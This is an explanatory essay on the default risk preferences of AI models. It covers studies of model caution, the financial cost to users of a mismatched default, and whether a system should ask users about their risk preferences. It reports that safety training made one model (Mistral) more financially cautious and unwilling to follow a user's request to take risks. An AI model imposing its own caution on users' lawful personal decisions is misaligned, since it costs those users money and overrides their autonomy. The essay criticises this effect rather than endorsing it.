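*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes a game in which players search for food near a predator. Repeated runs of a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an average risk preference of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.74 and 0.33 for people, so the model was slightly more cautious and much less varied. Since every run used the same model, the remaining spread must come from chance and from events in the game.

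This last comparison is the most relevant to a default. Even if different companies' models varied as much as people do, someone who used only one would still get that model's default.

### Can models predict how people in different countries choose?

A model's own default is different from its prediction of what someone else would choose. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. They used earlier surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing and 101 in Dhaka, all of them taxi drivers.

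For each respondent, the researchers told the model the person's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked it to choose between gambles as that person. They ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer. The table shows the average γ estimated from the respondents' real choices and from the models' predictions.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
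| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o predicted too much risk aversion in every city, and o1-mini did so everywhere except Hong Kong. These errors can be large. One Sydney gamble offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. A person with the real respondents' average γ would value it at about 7.3, and someone with GPT-4o's predicted γ at 1.7.

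GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but this is weak evidence that the model captures differences between the cities. The surveys in Sydney and Hong Kong used a different type of gamble from those in Dhaka and Nanjing, so the order could come from the gambles.

Song and colleagues repeated the predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing with instructions in Chinese. Both models' predictions moved further from the real choices in both cities, although Chinese is closer to the respondents' everyday language. The changes were small except for GPT-4o in Nanjing, where the predicted γ rose from 0.36 to 0.95. The real value was 0.13. A model could therefore treat two users with the same preferences differently because they write in different languages.

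Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict better. *Humans Are More Diverse* includes newer models, but it gave some of them a risk label instead of a country, age or gender. The labels strongly affected how these models played. The paper interprets a label as a prominent instruction, unlike a lasting human trait. A model can follow an instruction to play a cautious person without knowing how cautious a 60-year-old in Nanjing is likely to be.

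### How training changes a model's caution

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which is often called alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training can also make a model more cautious about money.

Across the 50 models tested, those with better safety rankings tended to take less risk, but the safety ranking accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in risk rankings. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers trained five models further on 178 questions with example answers. The answers were meant to teach the models to be harmless, helpful and honest, for example by refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

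The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, a small open model that had received little such training before.

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 | −36% |
| Dollars invested out of 10 in a gamble that pays on average | 5.65 | 1.05 | −81% |
| Riskiness of the gamble chosen (1–6) | 4.05 | 2.00 | −51% |
| Share put into an index fund instead of government bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 | −40% |

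Across all five models, a 10 per cent increase in the share of ethics questions answered correctly was associated with a 2 to 8 per cent decrease in risk-taking. GPT-4o already answered more than 90 per cent of these questions correctly, so the extra training could raise its score only a little.

Training on helpfulness or honesty alone also made Mistral more cautious, even though those questions didn't contain the word "risk". This counts against the explanation that the models learned to avoid the word, which appears in some of the harmlessness questions. The training may also have changed Mistral more broadly. Its score on a test of recognizing sentiment fell from 70 to 17 per cent, and Ouyang and colleagues note that it may have become more pessimistic. The other four models' sentiment scores hardly changed, so this explanation applies mainly to Mistral, which also had the most dramatic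 results.

Training for caution can stop a model from following a user's stated risk preference, but it doesn't always. When the researchers told the fully trained Mistral to love risk, it still invested nothing in the gamble. Under the same instruction, the version trained only to be harmless invested 9 dollars out of 10, more than the original model did.

Newer models have also not been consistently more cautious. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), newer OpenAI models took more risks in a gambling task than older ones. Their loss aversion, λ, fell below the neutral value of 1. At a λ of 0.9, for example, a model would accept an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 110. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was the least cautious of the five models whose ranking stayed the same.

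### Can developers choose a model's risk preference?

If a default can arise as a side effect of training, developers may also be able to set it on purpose. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared three ways of doing so in six small open models.

The simplest way to change a model's risk preferences is to tell it to be bold or cautious. This moved scores on a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance in the intended direction. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 25.6 by default, 42.2 when told to be aggressive and 14.7 when told to be cautious. The version without that training moved much less, from 27.8 by default to 31.2 when told to be aggressive and 21.4 when told to be cautious. So this kind of training, which can make a model more cautious, may also make it easier to steer.

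But "be cautious" doesn't specify how much average return to give up, so the researchers gave the models up to 40 examples of choices by an imaginary person with a known utility curve. Adding examples didn't bring the models' choices closer to that person's.

Further training worked much better. The most successful method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. Wang and colleagues used it to teach six risk preferences, including a γ of 1 and a strong taste for risk. The trained models made the target choice in 85 to 98 per cent of new gambles. The imaginary person's choices included some randomness, so even a perfect copy would have matched 94 to nearly 100 per cent of them.

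The training carried over only partly to other areas of life. On a questionnaire about five kinds of risk, the models' answers changed most for financial risks and much less for ethical, health, recreational and social ones. The model trained to seek risk also rated risky activities as less dangerous. Training aimed at risk preference may therefore change risk perception too. That would be a problem in an adviser, because a user who is happy to take risks still needs an accurate description of them.

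Buchanan and Foster also trained a version of Llama 3.1 towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one almost risk-neutral, and report that its choices closely matched both. Together, the two studies show that developers can set a default for financial gambles with some precision, at least in small models.

### Whose risk is it?

An AI system has different reasons for caution when it might harm someone than when a user is deciding about their own money. An AI agent that stops before deleting a company's files limits the damage its own mistake could do to other people. When an AI system advises a user against joining a start-up, it is applying a trade-off between risk and reward to that user's life, and the user may reasonably prefer a different one.

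Anthropic and OpenAI have published guidelines that ask their models to be cautious in their own actions but to give users more freedom in their own decisions. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic asks the model to take special care before potentially destructive actions. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. In its Model Spec (2025), OpenAI asks its models to minimize unwanted side effects of their actions, and to voice concerns about a user's plan while leaving the decision to the user. Neither company specifies how much average return a model should give up to reduce a user's risk.

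The experiments don't always separate the two kinds of caution. In the emergency task, choosing a less urgent category puts a patient in danger, and Sun and colleagues penalized missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms, so a cautious choice may be medically sound. In the investment task, the same degree of caution may cost an investor money for no good reason. Sun and colleagues found that models that were cautious in one of these tasks tended to be cautious in the other.

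The experiment with Mistral shows how training a model to be cautious about harm might also make it cautious about financial risk. Training it only to refuse harmful requests and give harmless answers was enough to make it describe itself as risk-averse every time it answered. But the reasons for refusing to help build a bomb don't imply that a user should hold fewer shares.

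## What does a single default cost users who differ from it?

A single default leaves users worse off when its advice doesn't fit their own risk preference. Economists can calculate this loss in a standard model of investment that goes back to Robert Merton's work in 1969. The model is only an illustration, because few real decisions involve only one safe and one risky asset. But it shows how quickly the loss grows as a user's preference moves away from the default, and why some mismatches are worse than others.

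### A formula for the mismatch

Suppose an AI system recommends putting a share a of a user's savings into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Let m be the expected excess return, which is how much more the risky asset earns than the safe one on average. Let s be the standard deviation of its return, which investors call volatility. The portfolio then earns a × m more than the safe asset on average, and its variance is a² × s². By the rule of thumb from the first section, a person with relative risk aversion γ would give up about γ/2 times the variance for certainty. Subtracting that leaves the benefit of taking the risk, expressed as a sure extra return:

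benefit = a × m − γ × a² × s² / 2

The benefit peaks where m = γ × a × s², which gives the best share for this user:

a₀ = m / (γ × s²)

Replacing m with γ × a₀ × s² in the first formula and rearranging gives

benefit = (γ × s² / 2) × [a₀² − (a − a₀)²]

At the best share, the last term is zero and the user gets the full achievable benefit, γ × s² × a₀² / 2. Any other share loses γ × s² × (a − a₀)² / 2. Dividing the loss by the achievable benefit leaves (a/a₀ − 1)². A system that assumes a risk aversion of γd recommends a = m / (γd × s²), so a/a₀ equals γ/γd, and

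fraction of the benefit lost = (γ/γd − 1)²

The return and the volatility have cancelled out. Only the ratio between the user's risk aversion and the assumed one matters.

For example, if the risky asset has an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, a system with a default of γd = 5 puts 0.05 / (5 × 0.04) = 25 per cent of everyone's savings into it. Benefits in the table are in percentage points of sure extra return a year.

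| User's γ | Best share in the risky asset | Benefit at the best share | Benefit at 25% | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.56 | 1.00 | 36% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 16.7% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.31 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 8.3% | 0.21 | −0.63 | 400% |

Small mismatches cost little because the loss depends on the square of the difference. The user with a γ of 4 would barely notice. The user with a γ of 2 gives up 0.56 points a year, or about 560 dollars on savings of 100,000. For the user with a γ of 10, the portfolio earns an extra 1.25 points on average, but its risk is as bad as losing 1.25 points, so the user does no better than with the safe asset. Anyone with a γ above 10, twice the default, would be better off keeping everything in the safe asset.

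### Too bold or too cautious

At worst, a default that is too cautious keeps a user out of the risky asset and loses them the whole benefit of holding it, but the harm from a default that is too bold has no such limit.

The asymmetry is less obvious when we measure losses in points instead of fractions. Under a default of 5, a user with a γ of 10 and a user with a γ of 2.5 each lose 0.31 points a year. In general, someone with twice the assumed risk aversion loses as many points as someone with half of it. But 0.31 points is everything the cautious user could have gained, and only a quarter of what the bolder user could have gained.

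The losses become unequal again when each user is given the other's portfolio. A default γ of 2 puts 62.5 per cent of savings at risk and costs a user with a γ of 10 about 5 points a year, while a default of 10 costs a user with a γ of 2 only 1 point. *Costs of Suboptimal Investments* (2025), a paper from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, found the same pattern in more realistic simulations that included inflation and changing interest rates. Very cautious savers did extremely badly under the strategy designed for bold savers, who lost less under the cautious one. A strategy designed for the average saver limited every group's losses.

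The Netspar paper also found that, at every level of risk aversion, the best share of equities was lower than Merton's formula predicts, partly because extreme events are more common than the formula assumes. A system that relied on the formula would therefore tend to recommend too much in equities, and mistakes in that direction can do the most harm.

Dees (2024) calculated the lifetime welfare loss from a "one size fits all" pension designed for a γ of 5. Bolder savers, with a γ of 3, lost 3.3 per cent, and cautious savers, with a γ of 10, lost 8.0 per cent. When the rules prohibited borrowing to buy shares, the loss fell to 5.5 per cent for the cautious savers and practically disappeared for the bolder ones. *The impact of investment behaviour for individual welfare* (2014) estimated that American households' own portfolio choices cost them, on average, less than 3 per cent of their combined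 assets and future earnings. The two studies measure welfare differently, but a default can evidently cost a cautious user more than people's own investment mistakes typically do.

An error about a user's circumstances can be even worse. Dees also considered people whose wages are linked to the stock market, as they might be in finance but not in public administration. If wages permanently fall by 0.13 per cent for every 1 per cent that shares fall, a pension that ignores the link can reduce their welfare by up to 12.7 per cent. That loss drops to 3.4 per cent without other lasting shocks to the person's income, such as becoming disabled. A system with the exact value of a user's γ could still give poor advice if it had no information about their job.

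### A cheaper fare with a catch

Most questions people ask an AI system involve smaller sums, where loss aversion can matter more than γ. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a flexible fare and a restricted one that is 60 dollars cheaper. There is a 10 per cent chance their plans will change, in which case the restricted fare will cost them an extra 400 dollars. The expected extra cost is 40 dollars, so the restricted fare saves 20 dollars on average.

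For someone with 30,000 dollars of wealth and a γ of 5, the risk reduces the value of that saving by only about 1.20 dollars. They would refuse only if their γ were above 60. Based on γ alone, almost everyone with that much wealth should buy the restricted fare.

Loss aversion gives a different answer. If the traveller takes the flexible fare as the reference point, the restricted fare offers a 90 per cent chance of gaining 60 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of losing 340. Its value to them is

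0.9 × 60 − λ × 0.1 × 340 = 54 − 34λ

Suppose a restricted fare saves travellers an average of 20 dollars over a flexible one. A traveller with a λ of 1, who weighs losses and gains equally, values the restricted fare at that average saving. One with a λ of 2.5, who weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as gains, counts it as 31 dollars worse than the flexible fare. The flexible fare is the better choice for anyone whose λ exceeds about 1.6, so a booking assistant that applies one value of λ to everybody could pick the wrong ticket for either traveller.

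The answer also depends on the reference point. A traveller who regards the restricted fare as the normal price sees the flexible fare as a certain loss of 60 dollars and the restricted one as a 10 per cent chance of losing 400. Loss aversion multiplies both by the same λ, so the traveller prefers the restricted fare whatever λ is. An assistant may therefore change which fare a user prefers by listing the flexible one first or calling it the standard ticket.

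Some evidence suggests that expectations set the reference point. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured how strongly 1,524 participants weighed losses and then changed what they could expect to receive. In one of their two experiments, students chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe for 20 cents each, knowing they had an even chance of instead getting a payment unrelated to their work. That payment was likely to be 20 dollars in one condition and likely to be nothing in the other. If the reference point were fixed, effort would be the same in both. Instead, the more loss-averse participants responded more strongly to the change, as the theory of expectation-based reference points predicts. In one experiment, however, people who weighed gains more heavily than losses responded in the opposite direction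 to the one the theory predicts.

Probability weighting could also make a traveller refuse the cheaper fare, even without loss aversion. With an α of 0.65 and a β of 1 in Prelec's formula, a 10 per cent chance is weighted as if it were about 18 per cent. The expected extra cost then feels like 72 dollars, which is more than the 60 saved. If the traveller is misjudging the odds, the assistant would help more by explaining them than by booking the flexible fare.

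### How widely does γ vary?

How much users lose from a single default depends on how much they differ from one another, and the best-known collections of estimates don't measure that. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), the working-paper version of the meta-analysis of γ described in the first section, collects estimates that vary enormously. The 590 from economics journals have a median of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 31, and the 431 from finance journals have a median of 17.8 and a standard deviation of 145.

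But these are differences between studies. They depend on the country, how often the data were collected and the assumed form of the utility function, and publication bias exaggerates the average estimate about sevenfold. Two research teams could estimate γ at 1 and 18 for the same population. The spread shows how uncertain economists are about the level of risk aversion, which is a separate problem from how much people differ.

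The most detailed evidence on differences between people comes from Swedish tax records. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) estimated γ from the savings and investments of 298,646 households between 1999 and 2007. The median was 7.5 and the standard deviation was 0.97, with 80 per cent of households between 6.5 and 9. With a default of 7.5, a user at either end of that range would lose no more than 4 per cent of the achievable benefit.

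If the default equals the average γ, the average fraction users lose is the square of the ratio of γ's standard deviation to its average. For the Swedish estimates, that is (0.97/7.74)², or 1.6 per cent. If these estimates captured the true spread of γ, a single default would cost most investors almost nothing.

The true spread of γ is probably wider than Calvet and colleagues estimated. They estimated it for 4,264 groups of similar households, averaging about 70 each, so differences within a group don't appear in the results. They also left out households that held no risky assets outside their retirement accounts, which may include many of the most cautious people. Their model attributes some of the variation in portfolios to differences in wealth and income instead of risk preference.

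The portfolios varied more. The median group held 63 per cent of its wealth in risky assets, and the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 45 to 90 per cent. If those shares reflected only risk preference and everyone were given the median share, people at the 45 per cent end would lose 16 per cent of their achievable benefit, and people at the 90 per cent end would lose 9 per cent. The initial risky share varied more between individual households, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, than between groups, where it was 22 points.

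Getting the level wrong is a larger danger, because it affects every user in the same direction. Calvet and colleagues' γ of 7.5 comes from a model that includes future wages and pensions. With their figures for risk and return, the simple formula above would turn that γ into a risky share of 26 per cent. The median group actually held 63 per cent, which in the formula requires a γ of about 3. An AI developer who put 7.5 into the simple formula would lose these investors about a third of their benefit, far more than they would lose from sharing one correct default.

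The same problem arises when comparing AI models with their users. The models tested on pairs of portfolios had an implied γ of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. They all look reckless if users have a γ of 7.5, but the most cautious ones look about right if that figure is 3.

Differences between countries are even harder to measure on this scale. In *Risk aversion at the country level*, Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo (2014) estimated γ in 80 countries without asking anyone about risk. They used Gallup data on how people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and calculated how quickly the rating levels off as income rises. The estimates averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.03 in Zimbabwe to 3.02 in Uzbekistan. Most of that range could be noise, though some real differences may exist. In 65 of the 80 countries, including Zimbabwe, the estimate was statistically compatible with 1. Sampling error alone should produce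 about 8 exceptions at the significance level they used, and they found 15. If the estimates were exact, a default of 1 would suit Ghana or Peru tolerably and Uzbekistan very badly.

### How widely does λ vary?

The average λ is better established than the average γ. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.96, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies changed the result much.

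That narrow interval describes the uncertainty about mean loss aversion, not the range across people. It narrows as researchers add studies, however much people differ. Someone with average loss aversion would refuse the restricted fare, but we can't tell from the average how many travellers would.

Estimates of individuals' λ conflict. In l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment, hardly any students were gain-seeking, meaning that they had a λ below 1. If the logarithm of λ follows a bell-shaped distribution, their results imply that about 70 per cent of the students would refuse the fare. In both of Campos-Mercade and colleagues' experiments, about a quarter of participants were gain-seeking.

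They also cite Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, who calculated that an average of 22 per cent of participants in laboratory studies were gain-seeking, but found that up to 59 per cent of the general population were. If the highest figure is right, most people would take the restricted fare, and a default based on the published average of about 2 would be wrong for them.

Careless answers, which are more likely in a general survey than in a laboratory, could make some people look gain-seeking. They can't be the whole explanation, because individual differences in λ are stable over time and are related to how much people gamble and invest in shares. Many of the laboratory participants were students, so the published average may describe an unusually loss-averse group.

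### When does the default matter?

An AI system doesn't need to know a user's risk preference when one option is at least as good as the others in every case. If two tickets have the same conditions and one is cheaper, users should buy the cheaper one whatever their γ or λ.

γ also matters little when the stakes are small, as in the fare example, but whether they are small depends on what the user can afford. Suppose a traveller would have 500 dollars left for the month after buying the flexible fare and could not borrow. The restricted fare would leave them with either 560 or 160 dollars. With a γ of 1, they would value that gamble the same as a certain 494 dollars, which is less than 500, so they should refuse the restricted fare.

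The cost of a default can also add up over many small decisions. An assistant that always books the flexible fare costs its user an average of 20 dollars a trip more than one that always books the restricted fare, or 400 dollars over 20 trips. If changes of plan are independent, always booking the restricted fare would leave the user worse off over the 20 trips only about 13 per cent of the time. A loss-averse user who would refuse the restricted fare for a single trip might well accept it for all 20.

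The default matters most for large decisions that are hard to reverse and come up only once or twice in a life, such as choosing between a secure and a less secure job. Suppose the secure job pays 40,000 dollars a year, and the other offers an 80 per cent chance of 56,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 20,000. The next table shows the sure salary that would be as good as the risky job for three people. The first lives entirely on their salary. The second also has 40,000 dollars of savings to spend during the year. The third has no savings but can return to the old job if the new one fails, which raises their worst outcome from 20,000 to 35,000.

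| User's γ | No savings | 40,000 dollars in savings | Can return to the old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,600 | 47,400 | 51,000 |
| 2 | 41,200 | 45,700 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 29,400 | 39,600 | 46,500 |
| 10 | 23,900 | 31,300 | 41,600 |

A user without savings should take the riskier job if their γ is below about 2.2 and decline it if their γ is higher. That threshold falls within the range of γ values found in the AI models tested. A system with a default γ of 1 would lead a user with a γ of 5 to take a job that is as bad for them as a $10,600 pay cut. A default of 5 would lead a user with a γ of 1 to turn down a job that is as good for them as a $5,600 raise.

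Savings move the turning point to a γ of about 4.8. With a right to return to the old job, everyone in the table should take the new one, so the default no longer matters. A user in this position could gain more from asking the old employer for a few months' leave than from measuring their γ exactly.

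## Should an AI system keep one default, set it by group, or ask each user?

A developer can apply one default to everybody, adjust it to facts such as the user's country and age, or have the system ask each user. One round of questions gives a considerably better estimate of the user's risk preferences than those facts do, but the estimate still has a large error. How closely the system should follow the answers depends on the decision and on whether the system's job is to act as the user would or to get good results for them.

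### Should the system copy the user?

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two kinds of AI agent in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as booking travel, with little supervision. A proxy agent copies its user's risk preference. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk preference chosen by its developer, and users at most pick from a small menu of such tools. The three worked with the research organisation Rethink Priorities on a grant from OpenAI.

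The choice between the two depends partly on whether people care about risk itself or only about results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins. The client has lost nothing if they were cautious only for the sake of the money, but if they also minded the danger, the adviser has exposed them to a risk they did not want. A proxy agent makes most sense for people who care about risk itself, and for tasks in which the system speaks for its user, such as writing emails.

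Clatterbuck and colleagues model the menu on retirement accounts. They reproduce three portfolios from the American broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The last column of the table adds the relative risk aversion, γ, for which each portfolio would be the best of the three.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Return per year | Standard deviation | Largest loss | Best for a γ of |
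|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 14.0% | more than 2.6 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 32.3% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | less than 1.7 |

The γ values assume that these returns continue and that the user's whole wealth is in the portfolio. The returns are compounded, so they already include the deduction for risk that someone with a γ of 1 would make. A portfolio's value to a user is therefore roughly its return minus (γ − 1) × s²/2, where s is the standard deviation. By this measure, the "moderate" portfolio suits only a narrow range of people, so a user who picks the middle option because it sounds average may choose badly.

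A menu has a practical advantage over a proxy agent tuned to one person, which has no record of results from other users. Many people use the same tool on a menu, so its developer can publish what happened to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel agent's record could show the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Users could then choose by results they understand.

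The developer can also exclude reckless options, which matters because the developer shares responsibility for what an agent does and because some risks fall on other people. Intermediate arrangements include a proxy agent with limits and a default that the system adjusts only partly to its user.

### Asking a question or learning from choices

A proxy agent needs good information about its user, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices between hypothetical gambles can supply it. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the money, and that their caution increased as real stakes rose but not as hypothetical stakes did. Different methods also rank the same people differently, as in the Basel and Berlin study, so a system that fits a detailed model to such choices will partly be fitting noise.

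The proposed alternative is to ask each user only how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answer puts the user into one of five classes, each with its own typical behavior. The system can then use feedback to adjust its behavior in one area, such as travel, without applying those adjustments to investments or health.

The reliability figures from the meta-analysis described earlier, 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for tasks, support this proposal. But in the study by Kosfeld and colleagues, unpaid choices between a gamble and sure sums best predicted paid choices, so for an agent that makes financial bets, a few such unpaid choices may be more useful than a general self-rating.

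Sorting users into broad classes also doesn't remove the noise in their answers. Suppose answers average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and two answers from the same person correlate at 0.55. If the system asked everyone again, only about four in ten users would fall into the same one of the five classes.

A system can reduce this problem by using an estimate between the average answer and the user's own. If the average is 5 and the test–retest correlation is 0.55, the best estimate for someone who answers 9 is 5 + 0.55 × 4, or about 7. That puts them in the second-boldest class instead of the boldest.

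Newer experiments by Wang and colleagues make offering a set of fixed risk profiles look more practical than imitating each user, at least for small models. Further training gave models a chosen risk preference, but examples of one person's choices did not. Developers can therefore build tools with fixed profiles, but training a separate model for each user would require many consistent choices from that person, which few users could provide.

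### How much does each kind of information help?

We can compare the sources of information by how far the system's best guess is likely to be from the user's lasting risk preference. We measure this error in standard deviations of lasting preferences, so a system with no information about its users has a typical error of 1.

The calculation uses the shares of variance from the Global Preference Survey and a test–retest correlation of 0.55, which implies that lasting differences make up 55 per cent of the variance in scores. Country accounts for 9 per cent of the total variance, or 16 per cent of the lasting part, so setting the default by country leaves an error of √(1 − 0.09/0.55), or about 0.91 standard deviations of the lasting preference. Country, sex, age and self-rated mathematical ability together account for 17 per cent of the total, so using all four reduces the error to √(1 − 0.17/0.55),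 or 0.83. Answers to the survey's own questions have a reliability of 0.55, so asking each user reduces it to √(1 − 0.55), or 0.67.

| What the system knows | Typical error | Guesses correctly whether the user is above average | Remaining cost of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| Country | 0.91 | 63% | 84 |
| Country, sex, age and mathematical ability | 0.83 | 69% | 69 |
| Answers to the survey questions, once | 0.67 | 77% | 45 |
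| Answers once, plus the four facts | 0.61 | 79% | 37 |
| Answers on two separate occasions | 0.54 | 82% | 29 |

The last column uses the previous section's result that the harm from a mismatch grows with the square of the error. It also assumes that a given difference on the survey scale always calls for the same change in the system's behavior. On that assumption, asking each user once removes more than half of the harm from a single default. Knowing all four facts removes less than a third, and country alone accounts for about half of that reduction.

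A single gambling task would do worse than the four facts. With a reliability of 0.25, it would leave an error of 0.87 even if it measured exactly the same preference as the survey. The weak correlations between tasks and self-ratings suggest that it doesn't.

The ranking of the first four rows depends on how reliable the answers are. Estimates of the test–retest correlation for questions like these are 0.5 to 0.6, which makes asking better than using the four facts. The two methods are equally good at a correlation of √0.17, or 0.41. At 0.33, asking would be worse, with an error of 0.82 compared with 0.70 for the four facts. A badly worded question or an inattentive user could reverse the order by lowering the correlation.

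The figures may also be too optimistic, because some of the consistency in people's answers may come from a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale. People may answer an AI system differently from an interviewer, too. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that people may feel less pressure to make a good impression on an AI system, but leave the question open.

A general risk preference is also an imperfect guide to preferences in any one area. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a German survey in which one common factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation in self-ratings across areas such as driving, health and money. If that share also holds for lasting preferences, estimating a user's preference in a particular area from one general answer leaves an error of √(1 − 0.6 × 0.55), or 0.82, compared with about 0.90 from the four facts. An agent that only handles investments should therefore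 ask about investments.

### Setting the default by group

Group defaults reduce the average error without requiring the user to answer any questions, but for most groups the reduction is tiny. If a system already adjusts for country, adding the user's sex lowers the typical error from 0.915 to 0.907. This would move the default closer to the preferences of about 53 per cent of people and further from those of the other 47 per cent.

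Country is a somewhat better guide than these other facts, but setting the default by country would still make the advice worse for a large minority. In a country whose average is one standard deviation above the typical country's, a default set to the national average would suit 59 per cent of people better than the world average would, and 41 per cent worse.

Those people could reasonably complain. A woman who is happy to take risks would get cautious advice because other women are cautious, and she might never find out that a man with the same savings got different advice. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the worry that such stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals. They also note that errors in the group estimates could spread advantages unevenly. If cautious advice steers women away from shares, for example, it could widen an existing wealth gap.

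The law may also restrict defaults set by group. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that let insurers charge women and men different premiums, even though the rule required them to base the difference on accurate statistics. The ruling concerned sex and insurance pricing, and a court might decide differently about financial advice or about age. But a developer can't assume that a real average difference makes unequal treatment lawful.

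Supporters of group defaults can reply that any single global default also favours somebody. A default set to the Western European average would be too cautious for the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, by 0.45 standard deviations on the survey scale. Using the world average would reduce that gap but not close it, and an average over the system's current users would favour the countries where most of them live.

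Differences in risk preferences are a good reason to examine whose preferences a global default fits, and to make it easy to change. They are a weaker reason to set different defaults by sex or age, because the gain is small and asking each user works better.

A system can also adjust to groups without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues found that changing only the language of the instructions changed the predictions of the models they tested, so developers who want one default need to test whether users who write in different languages get the same one.

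Some differences between groups reflect people's circumstances, which the system can ask about. A user's savings, debts and dependants affect how much risk they can bear, as in the earlier example of two jobs. Asking "How long could you manage without this income?" is less intrusive than guessing from the user's age, and the answer is directly relevant to the decision.

### Should an unknown user get the most cautious default?

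The philosopher Lara Buchak has a rule that covers cases where the system can't ask or the user doesn't answer. As Mogensen (2024) describes it in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, someone who decides for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates the extra weight with a choice between a dull job, with a utility of 4, and a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who follows expected utility theory would slightly prefer it.

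In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

This person keeps the dull job, although they value every outcome exactly as the first person does.

Mogensen cites Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. With that weighting, r(0.5) = 1/6. The ticket from the first section, with its even chance of 50 or 150 dollars, would then be worth 50 + 100/6, or about 67 dollars, if every dollar counted equally. Someone with a γ of about 3 would accept the same amount. If the person's utility is also logarithmic, the value falls to 60 dollars, which corresponds to a γ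 of almost 5. Both figures imply more caution than Buchanan and Foster found in any of the models they tested.

Buchak supports the rule with the example of a driver who discovers that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. This seems right even if all the passengers would have preferred to risk the drive.

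Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser was too cautious has lost a chance of something they valued and can reasonably complain. Insisting that losses matter more assumes the risk-averse view that the rule was supposed to justify. The seat belt example may also be persuasive partly because it involves a danger of injury, and it is less obvious that an assistant should buy everyone a flexible plane ticket.

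The investment model from the previous section gives only limited support to the rule. In that model, advice that is too bold can do more harm than advice that is too cautious. But if we measure losses in percentage points of return, the default γ that minimises the average loss is the users' average γ. If we measure them as a fraction of each user's achievable benefit, the best default is that average multiplied by 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of γ divided by its average. Even when v is 0.5, this default is only 25 per cent above the average.

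A moderately cautious default therefore does best on average, while Buchak's rule protects the most cautious reasonable user but leaves most others worse off. Someone who thinks nobody should have to bear more risk than they would accept may still prefer Buchak's rule. It is most attractive for losses a person can't recover from.

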